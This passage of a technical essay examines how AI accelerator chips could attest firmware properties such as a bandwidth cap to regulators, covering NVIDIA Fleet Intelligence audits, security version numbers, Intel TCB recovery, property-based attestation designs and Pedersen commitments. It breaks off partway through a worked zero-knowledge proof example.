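The draft includes a field for the purpose of the GPU's report and notes that a GPU can respond "out of band" for infrastructure attestation, meaning through a management channel separate from the software that uses the GPU. This could help with oversight outside confidential computing, since it might make it possible to check chips without involving the operator's workloads. The operator would normally control the management channel too, so the signature on the report would still be essential.

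### Verdicts on phones

Google's Play Integrity service is a precedent on a much larger scale. It tells the makers of an app, such as a bank, whether the app is running on a trustworthy Android phone. The bank's server receives no measurements, only labels for basic, device and strong integrity. The device label requires, among other things, an operating system that Google has certified. In May 2025, Google began requiring a security update from the past year for the strong label on Android 13 and later, so a phone could lose that label because its manufacturer had stopped issuing updates.

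The exclusion Sadeghi and Stüble worried about has happened here to some extent. GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, does not qualify for the device label, even though the phone's hardware can prove exactly which system it runs. App makers can make exceptions by checking the hardware's report, but this takes extra work to support a small number of users. A country with its own chip firmware could face the same problem if a treaty relied on another country's vendor for verdicts.

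The labels are also sometimes wrong. Owners of modified phones have passed the checks with attestation keys extracted from other phones. Google can revoke a stolen key when it finds one, but until then a bank that sees only the label cannot tell that something is wrong. A regulator of AI chips that received device identities might at least notice the same chip reporting from two places.

Apple's App Attest covers less. It lets an app maker's server check that a request comes from a genuine copy of its app on a genuine Apple device. The server checks Apple's certificate itself and doesn't receive a rating of the device's general security.

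### Fleet Intelligence and export audits

NVIDIA now plans to use Fleet Intelligence, its service that lets data-centre operators monitor their GPUs, in government audits. The operator installs a small program, the *agent*, on each machine to send data about temperature, power, errors and use to NVIDIA's cloud. When NVIDIA introduced the service in December 2025, it emphasised that the service was optional and that the agent could only read data. It also said that NVIDIA GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

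Less than a year later, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol in the previously optional service to become official NVIDIA partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which cited Bloomberg. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would also require "neoclouds" outside the United States, cloud companies that specialise in AI computing, to use the tool. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, the purpose is to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls within the US Commerce Department. NVIDIA said the tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs.

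The announcement covers identity and location, but the product can also check firmware. NVIDIA says the agent collects signed measurements from the GPU and sends them to NRAS, which compares them with the manifests and returns a pass or fail. The check runs daily or when the operator requests it. NVIDIA has not said whether the Commerce Department will receive these results or only the chips' identities and locations.

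The firmware check works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Fleet Intelligence can monitor Hopper chips such as the H100 but does not attest them. Hopper chips can produce signed reports, and NRAS can verify them, so the gap seems to be in the monitoring service rather than the chip. This gap matters for export control because smugglers have moved older chips. Tom's Hardware describes an investigation by C4ADS, a non-profit research group, which traced H100s and the even older A100s through trade routes in Southeast Asia. Without attestation, an audit of these chips would presumably have to rely on identifiers reported by software on the operator's machine, or on site inspections, which NVIDIA plans to continue.

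The location data raise a similar question. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, the operator assigns machines to "compute zones" that represent places such as a data centre, a state or a country. NVIDIA's *Usage* page for the agent says the zone is optional and that the operator can overwrite or delete it, so an auditor could not treat it as evidence of where a chip is. Tom's Hardware also reports that NVIDIA has developed a way to estimate location from how long signals take to cross the network, which would be harder to fake. It isn't clear which of the two the audits will use.

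An operator can also stop the reports by using the agent's command to unenrol a machine. That is a sensible feature for a company managing its own GPUs, but in an audit, auditors would have to treat a machine's disappearance from the system as a reason for an inspection. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that NVIDIA has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what the penalties will be.

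Fleet Intelligence hides little from anyone with access to it. Its machine pages show the exact driver and operating system versions as well as the result of the integrity check. Operators can download an inventory as a CSV file, but anyone can edit that file, so an auditor would do better to get the results directly from NVIDIA or ask for the signed tokens.

The agent also gathers data on NVLink and on the rest of the network, which is the closest any of these services comes to monitoring bandwidth. But the program that collects it runs on the operator's computer, and NVIDIA doesn't claim that the GPU signs the data.

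## What do security version numbers tell a verifier, and what do they leave out?

NVIDIA's verdicts rely on exact firmware versions, even if the regulator sees only a pass. Intel and AMD use a coarser measure for their server processors. Each updatable part of the firmware has a *security version number* (SVN), which the vendor raises when a release fixes a security flaw. Releases that only add features or fix ordinary bugs keep the old number, so many builds can share one SVN. To check whether a machine has the important fixes, a verifier only needs to confirm that the SVN meets a minimum, or *floor*.

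"The SVN is at least 5" is about the simplest property a chip can attest. The forum moderator Scott_R_Intel, in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, defines the SVN as a value for the "security worthiness" of a component in the *trusted computing base* (TCB). The TCB is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. The vendor decides which fixes deserve a higher number, and the verifier has to accept that judgement.

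### Why old firmware can't pass for new

SVNs would be useless if an operator could run old firmware and report the new number. Secure boot doesn't prevent this, because the vendor signed the old release too.

Many chips therefore store a minimum SVN in fuses. After an update, the chip burns another fuse to raise the minimum, and its startup code then rejects any firmware with a lower SVN. Nobody can restore a burnt fuse, so in the invented fleet, an operator couldn't restart a chip with release 7.0 between two checks if 7.0's SVN were below the fused minimum. But the chip also can't go back if the new release turns out to be faulty. If each increase burns one fuse and the chip has 32 fuses, the vendor can raise the minimum only 32 times.

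Intel has a lighter check for microcode, the lowest-level code in its processors. According to Scott_R_Intel, the processor rejects a microcode update if its SVN is lower than that of the microcode already loaded. This check alone would not stop someone from restarting the machine with an old BIOS that contains old microcode.

The other protection is to derive the chip's signing key from the SVN. One way to do this is with a chain of hashes:

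Kₙ₋₁ = H(Kₙ).

Suppose the chip's startup code holds a secret K₁₀₀ that no later firmware can read. If the next piece of firmware has security version number (SVN) 5, the startup code hashes the secret 95 times and passes the result, K₅, to the firmware, which uses it to make its signing key. Firmware with SVN 6 gets K₆ and can hash it once to get K₅, but firmware with SVN 5 can't compute K₆ because it would have to reverse the hash. An attacker who steals K₅ through a security hole can forge reports for SVN 5 and below, but not for SVN 6. The vendor can therefore restore trust in the same chip by fixing the hole and raising the SVN. An update can't restore trust if the attacker gets K₁₀₀, because the attacker can then compute the key for every SVN.

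Intel issues a separate certificate for a machine's signing key at each TCB level, which is a supported combination of SVNs. The verifier reads the SVNs from this certificate, so it doesn't have to rely on a number from the operator's software. In an older Intel scheme, firmware with a higher SVN moved the device into a different key group, and the device had to obtain new keys before others could trust it again.

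The H100's attestation key depends on measurements, so it changes even when a firmware update is unrelated to security. A key tied to the security version number would stay the same across all builds with that number, so its certificate would reveal less about the exact version.

An SVN check can't detect a stolen key if the key belongs to the current security version. Academic researchers behind the TEE.fail attack built a bot that used a genuine Intel key to produce fake attestations. Intel responded by updating its certificate revocation lists, but the verification tool that came with the bot used a saved copy of the old list, so it would have kept accepting the fakes. A verifier therefore needs a recent revocation list as well as a minimum SVN, and checking that list is harder if the chip hides its configuration.

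### A separate floor for each component

Suppose an accelerator has three firmware components, for startup, links and memory, and the regulator sets the floor at (3, 2, 5). A chip with SVNs (s₁, s₂, s₃) passes only if

s₁ ≥ 3, s₂ ≥ 2 and s₃ ≥ 5.

| Chip's SVNs | Startup | Links | Memory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 6) | 3 ≥ 3 | 2 ≥ 2 | 6 ≥ 5 | Pass |
| (4, 1, 7) | 4 ≥ 3 | 1 < 2 | 7 ≥ 5 | Fail |

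The failing chip has newer startup and memory firmware, and its numbers add up to 12 instead of 11. But its link firmware still has a known flaw, which the newer memory firmware doesn't fix. A verifier that added up the numbers, or compared only the first one, would accept the wrong chip.

Intel applies the same rule to 17 numbers. Sixteen belong to components such as microcode and BIOS modules, and the last belongs to a protected program that certifies the machine's attestation keys. For each type of processor, Intel publishes a signed file called *TCB information*, which lists several TCB levels in order. Each level has a status and a floor for each number. The verifier goes down the list and uses the first level at which the machine meets all the floors. If the example's vendor listed (3, 2, 5) as up to date and (3, 1, 5) as out of date, the chip with (4, 1, 7) would miss the first level,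 meet the second and count as out of date. A machine that meets no level is unsupported.

The main statuses are these:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| UpToDate | The machine has the latest fixes and no known security advisory applies |
| SWHardeningNeeded | The firmware is current, but the protected software needs its own changes to close a vulnerability |
| ConfigurationNeeded | The firmware is current, but a hardware setting leaves a vulnerability open |
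| OutOfDate | The machine lacks fixes that the latest TCB information requires |
| Revoked | Intel no longer trusts the machine at this level, for example because its keys have leaked |

ConfigurationNeeded exists because fully patched machines can still differ in ways that matter for security. For several flaws, Intel gives this status to processors with hyper-threading (which lets one core run two tasks at once) switched on. This is a useful precedent for a bandwidth cap because it shows that a vendor can include a setting in a verdict without publishing the rest of the configuration. However, Intel can't see whether the protected software contains the changes that SWHardeningNeeded calls for, so a machine can keep that status even though its software is safe.

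### What AMD and NVIDIA report

AMD's SEV-SNP, which protects virtual machines much as Intel's TDX does, also combines the SVNs of several components into a TCB version. Its attestation report includes several such versions. The *current* version describes the firmware that is running. The chip uses the *reported* version to derive its signing key. An operator can set this version lower than the current one but not higher, so a data centre can install an update before it has the certificates for the new keys. The *committed* version is the lowest to which the firmware allows a rollback.

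The committed version matters most to a regulator that can't watch a machine all the time. If a machine runs version 9 but has committed to version 7, its operator could return to version 7 after the check. A regulator that requires at least version 8 should therefore check the committed version against that minimum. It would also need to know whether the commitment survives a full restart, as a burnt fuse does.

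NVIDIA's GPUs don't give verifiers a comparable number. Neither NVIDIA's list of claims nor Intel's sample results for Blackwell GPUs include an SVN. In the draft by Kostal and colleagues, the section on the Intel host includes the component SVNs, the TCB status and the date of the TCB level, but the section on the GPU doesn't mention an SVN.

The GPU may still have SVNs internally. NVIDIA's open-source driver reads version fuses on the chip when it selects a signature for certain firmware, which suggests that the chip can reject some old releases. The draft also has the verifier compare "DiceTcbInfo" structures in the GPU's certificates with reference values. This standard format has an optional SVN field, but the result shows only whether the structures matched.

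An ordinary version number is a poor substitute for an SVN. Suppose a vendor maintains two driver series and fixes the same flaw in 570.200 and 590.50. Release 590.48 has a higher number than 570.200 but lacks the fix. Requiring at least 570.200 would let 590.48 through, and requiring at least 590.50 would reject 570.200 even though it has the fix. If both fixed releases had SVN 6 and all earlier releases in each series had SVN 5 or lower, the verifier could simply require SVN 6 or higher.

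### From a flaw to a new floor

Raising the minimum accepted security version number is the last step of *TCB recovery*, the process of restoring trust after a flaw by updating firmware and rejecting the old version. Intel numbers its recoveries, and number 21 concerned the TDX module, Intel's software for managing protected virtual machines.

Google assessed the security of TDX 1.5 in the second and third quarters of 2025 and found vulnerabilities in the latest production release. Intel fixed them in module versions 1.5.24, 1.5.25 and 2.0.14, depending on the processor. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, recovery 21 requires these same versions. Google found no evidence that anyone had exploited the vulnerabilities against its customers.

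| Date | Event | What happens to an unpatched machine |
|---|---|---|
| Second and third quarters of 2025 | Google examines TDX 1.5 | It still counts as up to date |
| 10 February 2026 | Intel discloses the flaws and publishes the new floor as an "early" update | It fails with a verifier that asks for the early update, but the default floor doesn't change |
| From February 2026 | Operators install the new module and attest again | It passes the new floor once patched |
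| 11 August 2026 | Intel discloses further flaws in the TDX module | It may now have both old and new flaws |
| 10 February 2027 | The February 2026 floor is due to become the default | It fails with every verifier that uses Intel's current information |

Installing the patch can be quick. Some systems can load a new TDX module while running, and others need a restart. Other recoveries take more work. Recovery number 20, from August 2025, required a new BIOS on many machines, which operators had to get from the equipment manufacturer. After the update, the operator gets a certificate for the higher TCB level and the machine signs a new report. An old report still accurately records the old level, so the verifier has to ask for a new one.

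The default changes after a twelve-month grace period because, Intel explains, an immediate change could lock out a large share of a service's users. Cloud companies need time to patch all their machines, and updates can cause new problems. In 2022, Intel delayed enforcing one set of updates after they caused malfunctions on some products.

The period is long compared with how often new flaws appear. On 11 August 2026, Intel (2026) disclosed three more vulnerabilities, one of them rated high, in TDX modules up to versions 1.5.28 and 2.0.16. The affected versions included those that recovery 21 had required in February. By Intel's schedule, its default floor that day was still the one from May 2025. Operators can patch without waiting for the floor to rise. Flashbots, which runs services on TDX machines, reports in its *TDX Security Update 2026.08.11* (2026) that it had patched all its affected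 systems before Intel published two other disclosures that day, although it still had to patch some hosts that it considered safe.

In *Act now*, Beekman (2025), who works at Fortanix, a company that sells confidential computing software, criticised Intel for keeping several sets of TCB information valid at once. The sets used to be at most six weeks apart, but the gap grew to six months for a recovery in March 2024 and twelve months for one in November 2024. A verifier that relied only on Intel's signature could not tell an old set from the current one, so a cloud company could supply an old set and avoid the new floor. In 2025, Intel began publishing a signed list of recovery numbers that lets verifiers spot an old set. A regulator would have to check the recovery number or make sure that its verifier does.

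A relying party can also choose its own grace period. One sample rule in Intel's *Platform TCB* accepts an out-of-date machine for seven months after the date of its TCB level. The out-of-date host in the sample token from Kostal and colleagues would pass under this rule with about 11 days to spare, because its TCB level dates from 14 May 2025 and the token from 2 December. Even small mistakes in such a rule could change which machines pass. According to a comment in Intel's sample code, a machine must be both up to date and within the seven months, but the code accepts a machine that meets either condition.

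Vendors also make mistakes when setting floors. In mid-May 2025, Intel set the early floor for recovery 19 too high for some processors. Scott_R_Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* explains that attestation required a BIOS update when microcode loaded by the operating system should have been enough. Intel planned the correction for 8 August, about twelve weeks later. Until then, operators who had installed a sufficient fix could not get the best attestation result.

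Finally, a machine can stop passing attestation because it is old. Once Intel stops servicing a product, it no longer checks that product for vulnerabilities, and from the next TCB recovery on, attestation under the newest TCB information gives no positive result. Intel may sell extended servicing before that point. Withholding a positive result from unserviced machines makes sense for customers who want to protect secrets, but a regulator might still be interested in an old accelerator that keeps to its bandwidth cap.

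### Why a higher number doesn't guarantee a cap

SVNs put releases in order by their security fixes, and a bandwidth cap doesn't have to follow that order. Suppose the vendor in the invented example assigned the following numbers and later published release 7.5, which fixes a serious security flaw but also adds a command that lifts the cap:

| Release | SVN | Certified for the 400 GB/s cap? |
|---|---|---|
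| 7.0 | 4 | No |
| 7.1 | 4 | Yes |
| 7.2 | 5 | Yes |
| 7.3 | 5 | Yes |
| 7.5 | 6 | No |

No SVN floor accepts exactly the three certified releases. A floor of 4 also accepts 7.0 and 7.5. A floor of 5 still accepts 7.5 and rejects 7.1, and a floor of 6 accepts only the release without a reliable cap. A floor can represent a property only if every release at or above some SVN has the property and every release below it lacks it. That is roughly true of "contains the fix for flaw X", because vendors rarely remove security fixes on purpose, but they might remove a bandwidth cap because many customers would pay for a faster chip.

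Anti-rollback makes this worse. If installing 7.5 burns the fuse for SVN 6, the chip can never return to 7.3, and the operator would have to wait for a new release with both the fix and the cap. A regulator that demanded the latest SVN could put a whole fleet in this position.

The regulator still needs to set a minimum security level, because a security hole might let an operator bypass the cap or fake the measurements. It would therefore have to require both a sufficient SVN and a property certificate. After a recovery, the certifier would have to issue certificates for the patched firmware. If an operator refuses to reveal exact versions, revealing SVNs instead could be a compromise.

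### A separate counter for governance flaws

A vendor could add a second counter, g, that rises only when a release fixes a flaw in a governance property. Release 7.0 would have g = 0. Release 7.1, the first with a reliable cap, would have g = 1, as would 7.2 and 7.3. The rule "g is at least 1" would select exactly the three certified releases.

But the rule fails with 7.5, because the counter records fixes but not new flaws. This release doesn't fix a governance flaw, so g stays at 1 and the chip passes. The scheme would need a second rule that allows a release to have g = 1 only if someone has confirmed that the cap still works. Release 7.5 would then get g = 0. If the chip also stored the minimum for g in fuses, it wouldn't start 7.5 at all, so an operator couldn't remove the cap by installing that release.

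With that addition, the counter would be most useful for withdrawing approval. Suppose researchers found a rare sequence of commands that lifted the cap in 7.1, 7.2 and 7.3. The vendor could fix it in 7.6 with g = 2, and the regulator could raise its floor to 2. All three flawed releases would fail together, and the regulator wouldn't have to know which one a chip was running.

A one-year grace period would be far too long for such a flaw. A cloud customer normally wants the company to install security fixes, but an operator under a bandwidth cap may prefer to keep the flaw. Public disclosure would show the operator how to lift the cap, and a large training run could finish before the new floor took effect. The regulator would need a grace period of perhaps days or weeks, and the vendor would have to deliver the fix before the details became public.

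The counter is only as reliable as whoever assigns the numbers. If the vendor assigns them alone, it can label 7.5 with g = 1, and the regulator still has to trust the vendor about the cap. A certifier could instead add its own signature to the number. For the chip to enforce this, the startup code would have to check a second signature, which existing chips may be unable to do. The certifier could then delay urgent security fixes by refusing to sign. Rival states might each want to sign every release, and each could then block the other's updates.

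The power to raise the fused minimum is even more sensitive. Anyone who could raise it without supplying suitable firmware could stop the chips from starting, which would make the counter a kill switch. A regulator could avoid this by setting its minimum in the verifier's policy instead of in the fuses. A chip with outdated firmware would then fail the check but keep running, and the regulator would have to act on the failure.

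One counter would also not be enough to cover several properties. A release might have a working bandwidth cap but a broken location check, so the regulator would need a separate number and floor for each property, as Intel has for each component. If one country required a feature that another prohibited, no ordering of releases would suit both. A certificate that names the property would work better there, because it doesn't require later releases to be better than earlier ones.

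## Where can a measurement be turned into a property?

A translator matches a chip's measurement with a property certificate. Its location largely determines who learns the exact firmware version and what an attacker has to break to make an uncapped chip pass. Researchers have proposed putting the translator on a separate server, on the host computer, in the startup code or inside the security chip. Nearly all of these designs are for ordinary computers and would need some adaptation for an AI accelerator.

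### A proxy between the chip and the regulator

Poritz and colleagues proposed a *verification proxy*, a service that stands between the device and the verifier. The device sends the proxy an ordinary exact report, and the verifier receives only the properties that the proxy derives from it. For an accelerator, a check would run like this:

1. The regulator sends the proxy a nonce, the chip's public attestation key and a list of the certifiers it trusts.
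2. The proxy sends the chip a nonce, which can be a different one. The operator's software decides whether to trust this proxy with the measurements.
3. The chip signs its measurements, and the operator's machine sends them to the proxy over an encrypted channel, together with a log that helps to identify the components.
4. The proxy works out the configuration and looks for property certificates from certifiers on the list.
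5. The proxy signs a reply containing the regulator's original request and the properties it found.

The regulator names the chip's key in the first step, so it can still count chips. It can also trust different parties for different facts. For example, it might trust the vendor to say which file belongs to release 7.2, but want someone else to certify that 7.2 enforces the cap.

A pass can still reveal the version if few configurations qualify. Poritz and colleagues mention a verifier that trusts only one software vendor, so any device that passes must be running only that vendor's software. In the invented fleet, a device that passes could normally be running any of three releases. If the regulator accepted only a certifier that had so far examined just 7.2, every pass would reveal that the device was running 7.2.

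The operator has to trust the proxy to keep the firmware version secret, and the regulator has to trust it to report the properties correctly. An attacker who compromised the proxy could leak the versions of all 10,000 chips and sign a false pass for each one without touching any of them.

NVIDIA's verdict service is already an online translator of this kind, though it doesn't check a bandwidth cap. Poritz and colleagues suggest running the proxy on a dedicated machine with its own TPM, so that both sides can check the proxy's software by exact attestation. This is practical because there would be only a few approved versions, and nobody needs to hide them. They also suggest that a company's firewall could act as the proxy for its employees' computers. This would keep version information inside the company, but a regulator would have to rely on a machine owned by the company it was checking.

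The proxy can also run on the machine being checked. A microkernel, a very small operating system core, then keeps the proxy and the checked system in separate compartments, and the verifier sees the exact measurement of only the proxy's compartment. On an AI server, the proxy could run in a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX. But an operator who obtained a genuine Intel key, as the TEE.fail researchers did, could pretend to be running the approved proxy.

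### A security chip that checks the certificate itself

Sadeghi and Stüble would prefer to avoid a separate translator by extending the TPM. The extended chip already holds its own measurement S. It receives the requested property P, the certifier's public key pk, a certificate that pairs a configuration S′ with a property P′, and a nonce r. It checks the certificate's signature with pk and then checks that

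P′ = P and S′ = S.

If everything matches, the chip signs P and r. The operator knows which firmware it installed, but neither the vendor nor the regulator has to see the measurement.

In Sadeghi and Stüble's formula, the signed result doesn't include the certifier's key, pk. This would be a serious gap for a regulator, because the operator's software supplies that key. An operator could create its own key pair, certify release 7.0 and give the chip both the key and the certificate. The chip's checks would pass, and it would sign the property. To prevent this, the chip should either sign pk along with P and r or accept only certifier keys that the manufacturer built in.

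With that correction, the design requires little extra trust, since a broken security chip could also report false exact measurements. An attacker who extracted one chip's key could fake passes only for that chip. A bug in the checking code would be worse, because every chip of the same model would have it.

The main drawback is a more complicated security chip. An accelerator with secure boot already checks signatures, so the extra work might be modest. NVIDIA may be able to add the check to existing GPUs if it can update the firmware that produces the reports. If that code is fixed in the hardware, the design needs a new chip. Either way, NVIDIA would also have to change the attestation key's certificate, which currently identifies the firmware.

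Withdrawing a certificate is harder, because a chip that works offline would keep accepting an old one after researchers found a flaw in the cap. Sadeghi and Stüble call short validity periods a simple but unsatisfying solution. The certifier could implement them by reissuing all valid certificates each week, giving them all the same week number. The chip would sign this number together with the property, and the regulator could then reject old numbers without learning which release the chip runs.

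Sadeghi and Stüble also describe a version with group signatures. The certifier gives each approved configuration its own private key, but one public key, which represents the property, verifies all their signatures. The verifier can't tell which private key made a signature. The certifier has to bind each private key to its configuration, or an operator could use the key for 7.2 while running 7.0.

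### A trusted service on the host

If the TPM cannot be changed, Sadeghi and Stüble propose doing the translation in a *trusted attestation service*, a program on the computer being checked. It receives a request for a property, gets an exact report from the TPM and returns only the property. This is similar to running IBM's proxy on that computer, and the program is likewise only as secure as the system beneath it.

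They considered the ordinary operating systems of 2004 unsuitable, partly because an administrator could bypass every protection. They instead assumed a small security kernel that prevents other programs from reading or changing the service and gives the service a secure connection to the verifier. Even then, an attacker could eavesdrop on the memory bus, which is easier than eavesdropping inside a dedicated security chip. On an AI server, both the administrator and the person with access to the memory bus may work for the operator. A compromised service could falsely report that every accelerator connected to that host had passed.

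Updates to the service also need care, because the TPM seals the service's secret key to one exact configuration. Sadeghi and Stüble let the old version transfer the key to the new one if a certificate shows that both have the same properties. If the certificate is wrong, the old version could transfer the key to one that reports false properties.

### Recording the property at startup

The translation can also happen before the measurement reaches the register. Kühn, Selhorst and Stüble (2007), in *Realizing property-based attestation and sealing with commonly available hard- and software*, and Korthaus, Sadeghi and colleagues (2009), in *A practical property-based bootstrap architecture*, use the boot loader, the program that loads the operating system. In outline, a boot loader of this kind hashes the next component, finds a valid property certificate for it and records the property in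 place of the hash:

new value = H(old value ‖ P).

Releases 7.1, 7.2 and 7.3 would all produce the same register value, which an unmodified TPM could sign. The boot loader and everything that starts before it would still appear as exact hashes. A compromised boot loader could record the cap for firmware that doesn't have one, and nobody could detect this from the register later, because the register would no longer contain the firmware's hash.

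Identical values also make it easier to go back to an old version. If the certifier withdraws its approval of 7.1 because of a flaw but the boot loader doesn't know this, an operator can reinstall 7.1 and get the same register value as with 7.3. Korthaus and colleagues claim to solve this *version rollback* problem without contacting a trusted third party, even if the TPM's owner is untrusted. Both conditions matter for AI chips, since the owner is the party under inspection and a data centre may not want its chips to depend on an outside service at every startup. An accelerator could get similar protection from a counter for governance flaws, with the minimum accepted value stored in fuses.

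Korthaus and colleagues also apply their design to secure boot on mobile devices. An accelerator with property-based secure boot could refuse to start firmware that had no certificate for the cap. The chip would then enforce the rule itself, and whoever issued the certificates would control which firmware the chip could run.

On an NVIDIA GPU, changing the register would not be enough, because the attestation key also depends on the firmware measurements. The vendor could derive the key from the property instead, but then all three releases would share a key. An attacker who stole it through a vulnerability in 7.1 could also forge reports that appeared to come from 7.3. Deriving the key from both the property and the SVN would let the vendor recover from such a theft while still hiding the exact release.

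*Secure Operations on Tree-Formed Verification Data* (Schmidt, Leicher and colleagues, 2010) proposes a way to hide only part of a configuration. Its extended TPM arranges measurements in a tree of hashes, where each branch represents a group of components. An outside certifier examines the signed value of one branch and issues a certificate for it, which the device inserts into the tree. An accelerator could use this to hide its link firmware behind a property while still reporting its startup firmware exactly.

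The certificate can either reveal the branch's original value or conceal it and be tied to the chip's attestation key instead. The update command that Schmidt and colleagues describe checks the old value in the tree but not the certificate that replaces it. An operator might therefore be able to change the firmware and insert an old certificate. The certifier can include a time stamp, which would at least limit how long an old certificate could be used this way.

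### Checking behaviour while the program runs

The verifier can send its own test or monitor to Haldar and colleagues' trusted virtual machine, which runs it and returns a signed result. The verifier still has to check the virtual machine, its standard libraries and everything beneath them by exact hash.

Haldar and colleagues built a prototype by modifying a Java virtual machine. In one experiment, a monitor checked that a file-sharing program gave its true network address and offered only files it had. Exchanging 5,000 pairs of messages took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds with or without the monitor. In another experiment, a server tested the speed and numerical precision of computers that had volunteered to search for large prime numbers. The prototype had no trusted hardware, so its signatures relied on the operating system.

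Their code analysis wouldn't work on most chip firmware, but monitoring might. A separate security processor on the invented chip could read the byte counters on all twelve ports and sign the highest total for any millisecond. This would detect a cap that someone lifted after startup. The counters would have to be in hardware that the main firmware can't alter, and the monitor would have to run without gaps. A compromised monitor could report low traffic. The result would also cover only what the chip did while it was monitored, whereas the certified property covers everything it could do.

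A regulator who supplies the test could use it to learn the version that the attestation is meant to hide. A test that hashes the firmware and returns "yes" if it is version 7.1 would reveal the release in a single bit. The operator would therefore need to approve each test or accept only tests from an agreed list.

### Properties of a training run

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) attests properties of machine-learning operations, such as that a particular model was trained on a particular dataset with particular settings. The prototype runs on an NVIDIA H100 and a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX. It hashes the inputs, performs the operation, hashes the outputs and includes the hashes in a signed Intel report, together with evidence about the GPU. The verifier doesn't need to see the dataset or the model.

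Large datasets stay on disk, where the operator could change them, and training reads the records in random order. The system therefore hashes each record dᵢ together with its position i as it reads it, and multiplies the results:

dataset hash = h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n) mod q,

where q is a large prime. The order of multiplication doesn't affect the product, but a changed record does.

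In PAL\*M, the verifier receives the measurements and decides whether the property holds, using reference values from a trusted authority. Intel and NVIDIA supply the values for their own components, and the prototype uses NVIDIA's remote service to check the GPU. Someone also has to provide the expected hash of the protected virtual machine, and of a dataset or model if the verifier wants to recognise it. PAL\*M protects the contents of the training run, but because the verifier sees the measurements, it doesn't hide the firmware version from the verifier. A compromised authority could approve a virtual machine that reports false hashes.

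The time the measurements add depends on the task. Training GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, took about 401 minutes on the protected machine without them. The measurements added about 3 seconds when the dataset fitted in memory and 24 minutes when it stayed on disk. A bandwidth cap is meant to limit distributed training, but Chantasantitam and colleagues leave proofs for that kind of training to future work. They also exclude physical attacks.

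### Choosing a place for the translator

The operator knows its own firmware version in every design, so the table lists only who else learns it.

| Design and place on an AI system | Who else learns the version | What must be trusted, besides the certificates | Hardware change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification proxy in a vendor's or third party's cloud | Whoever can read the proxy's data | The chip's measurements and the proxy | None on the accelerator |
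| Proxy or attestation service on the operator's host | Nobody, unless the translator leaks it | The chip's measurements, the translator, the kernel beneath it and the host's protection against its owner | None on the accelerator, but the host needs a TPM or similar protection |
| Extended security processor on the accelerator | Nobody | The security processor | A firmware update at best, otherwise a new chip |
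| Boot loader in the accelerator's firmware | Nobody, though the boot loader's own version is visible | The startup code and the boot loader | Changed startup code and probably a new way to derive keys |
| Certified branch of a measurement tree | The outside certifier, and the verifier if the certificate reveals the value | The security processor and the certifier's online service | New functions in the security processor |
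| Behaviour monitor on a separate security processor | Nobody, if the tests can't reveal it | The monitor, everything beneath it and the counters | Protected traffic counters, and a security processor that can read them |
| PAL\*M on the host and GPU | The verifier | Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware, and the authorities' reference values | None on a server with TDX and an H100 |

A cloud proxy is the easiest to introduce because it can use the reports that chips already produce. But Poritz and colleagues warn that a proxy should not attest to a property unless the measurements cover all the software involved. Today's public GPU documents don't show that the measurements cover every setting that affects bandwidth, so a proxy following this rule could not certify the cap.

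The extended security processor has an advantage for rival states because no outside service collects the firmware versions, but both sides have to trust hardware designed by the manufacturer. With cryptographic proofs, an ordinary program on the host could do the translation without the regulator having to trust that program, though the regulator would still rely on the chip to measure and sign correctly. With a proxy, the regulator would also need a way to inspect the proxy's code, because its hash shows only that the approved program is running.

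## How can a chip prove a property without showing its measurement?

A chip can sign a *commitment* instead of its measurement. The commitment is a value that fixes the measurement without revealing it. The operator's computer then proves that the hidden measurement belongs to approved firmware. The regulator can check the proof without trusting that computer, but needs another reason to believe that the approved firmware enforces the cap.

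### Pedersen commitments

As Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, notes, a hash hides a file only if the file is too unpredictable to guess. The four releases in the invented example are easy to guess, so a plain hash wouldn't hide them. A commitment solves this by mixing in a random number. The scheme that Torben Pedersen published in 1991 uses the formula

C = g^cs · h^r mod P.

Here cs is the chip's configuration written as a number, r is a secret random number, and P is a large prime. "mod P" means the remainder after division by P. The powers of the public numbers g and h repeat after Q steps, where Q is another large prime, so exponents only matter mod Q.

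As an example with small numbers, let P = 23, Q = 11, g = 3 and h = 2, and suppose the chip has configuration 4 and picks r = 5. When divided by 23, 3⁴ = 81 leaves remainder 12 and 2⁵ = 32 leaves 9. The product of these remainders, 12 × 9 = 108, leaves 16, so the commitment is C = 16.

Someone who sees the 16 learns nothing about the configuration, because every configuration gives 16 for some value of r. For example, configuration 7 gives 16 when r = 3, and configuration 9 does when r = 9. Even unlimited computing power wouldn't help, since all the possibilities are equally likely. Cryptographers call this *perfect hiding*.

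A commitment also has to be *binding*, meaning the operator can't later claim a different configuration. To pass off configuration 4 as configuration 7, the operator would have to find r = 3. With toy numbers, this takes a few seconds of trial and error. With a P of several hundred digits, it would require solving the *discrete logarithm problem*, which means finding x given only h and h^x mod P. Nobody knows a practical way to do this on an ordinary computer.

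Binding fails if the operator knows how g and h are related. In the toy case, 2 = 3⁷ mod 23, and an operator who knew the exponent 7 could open the commitment as any configuration. The regulator should therefore make sure that nobody could have chosen g and h with a known relation. It could, for example, derive them from the hash of a public text.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

The operator still has to show that the hidden configuration is approved. It can use a *zero-knowledge proof*, which *zkSBOM* (2026) defines as a protocol that convinces a verifier of a statement without revealing anything beyond its truth. An honest prover always succeeds, and a dishonest one has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier.

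The simplest useful example is a proof that someone knows the exponent x in y = h^x, calculated modulo 23. Suppose h = 2 and y = 9. The prover knows that x = 5, which is correct because 2⁵ = 32, and 32 leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23.

1. The prover picks a random number a = 7 and sends z = 2⁷ mod 23 = 13.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge, c = 3.
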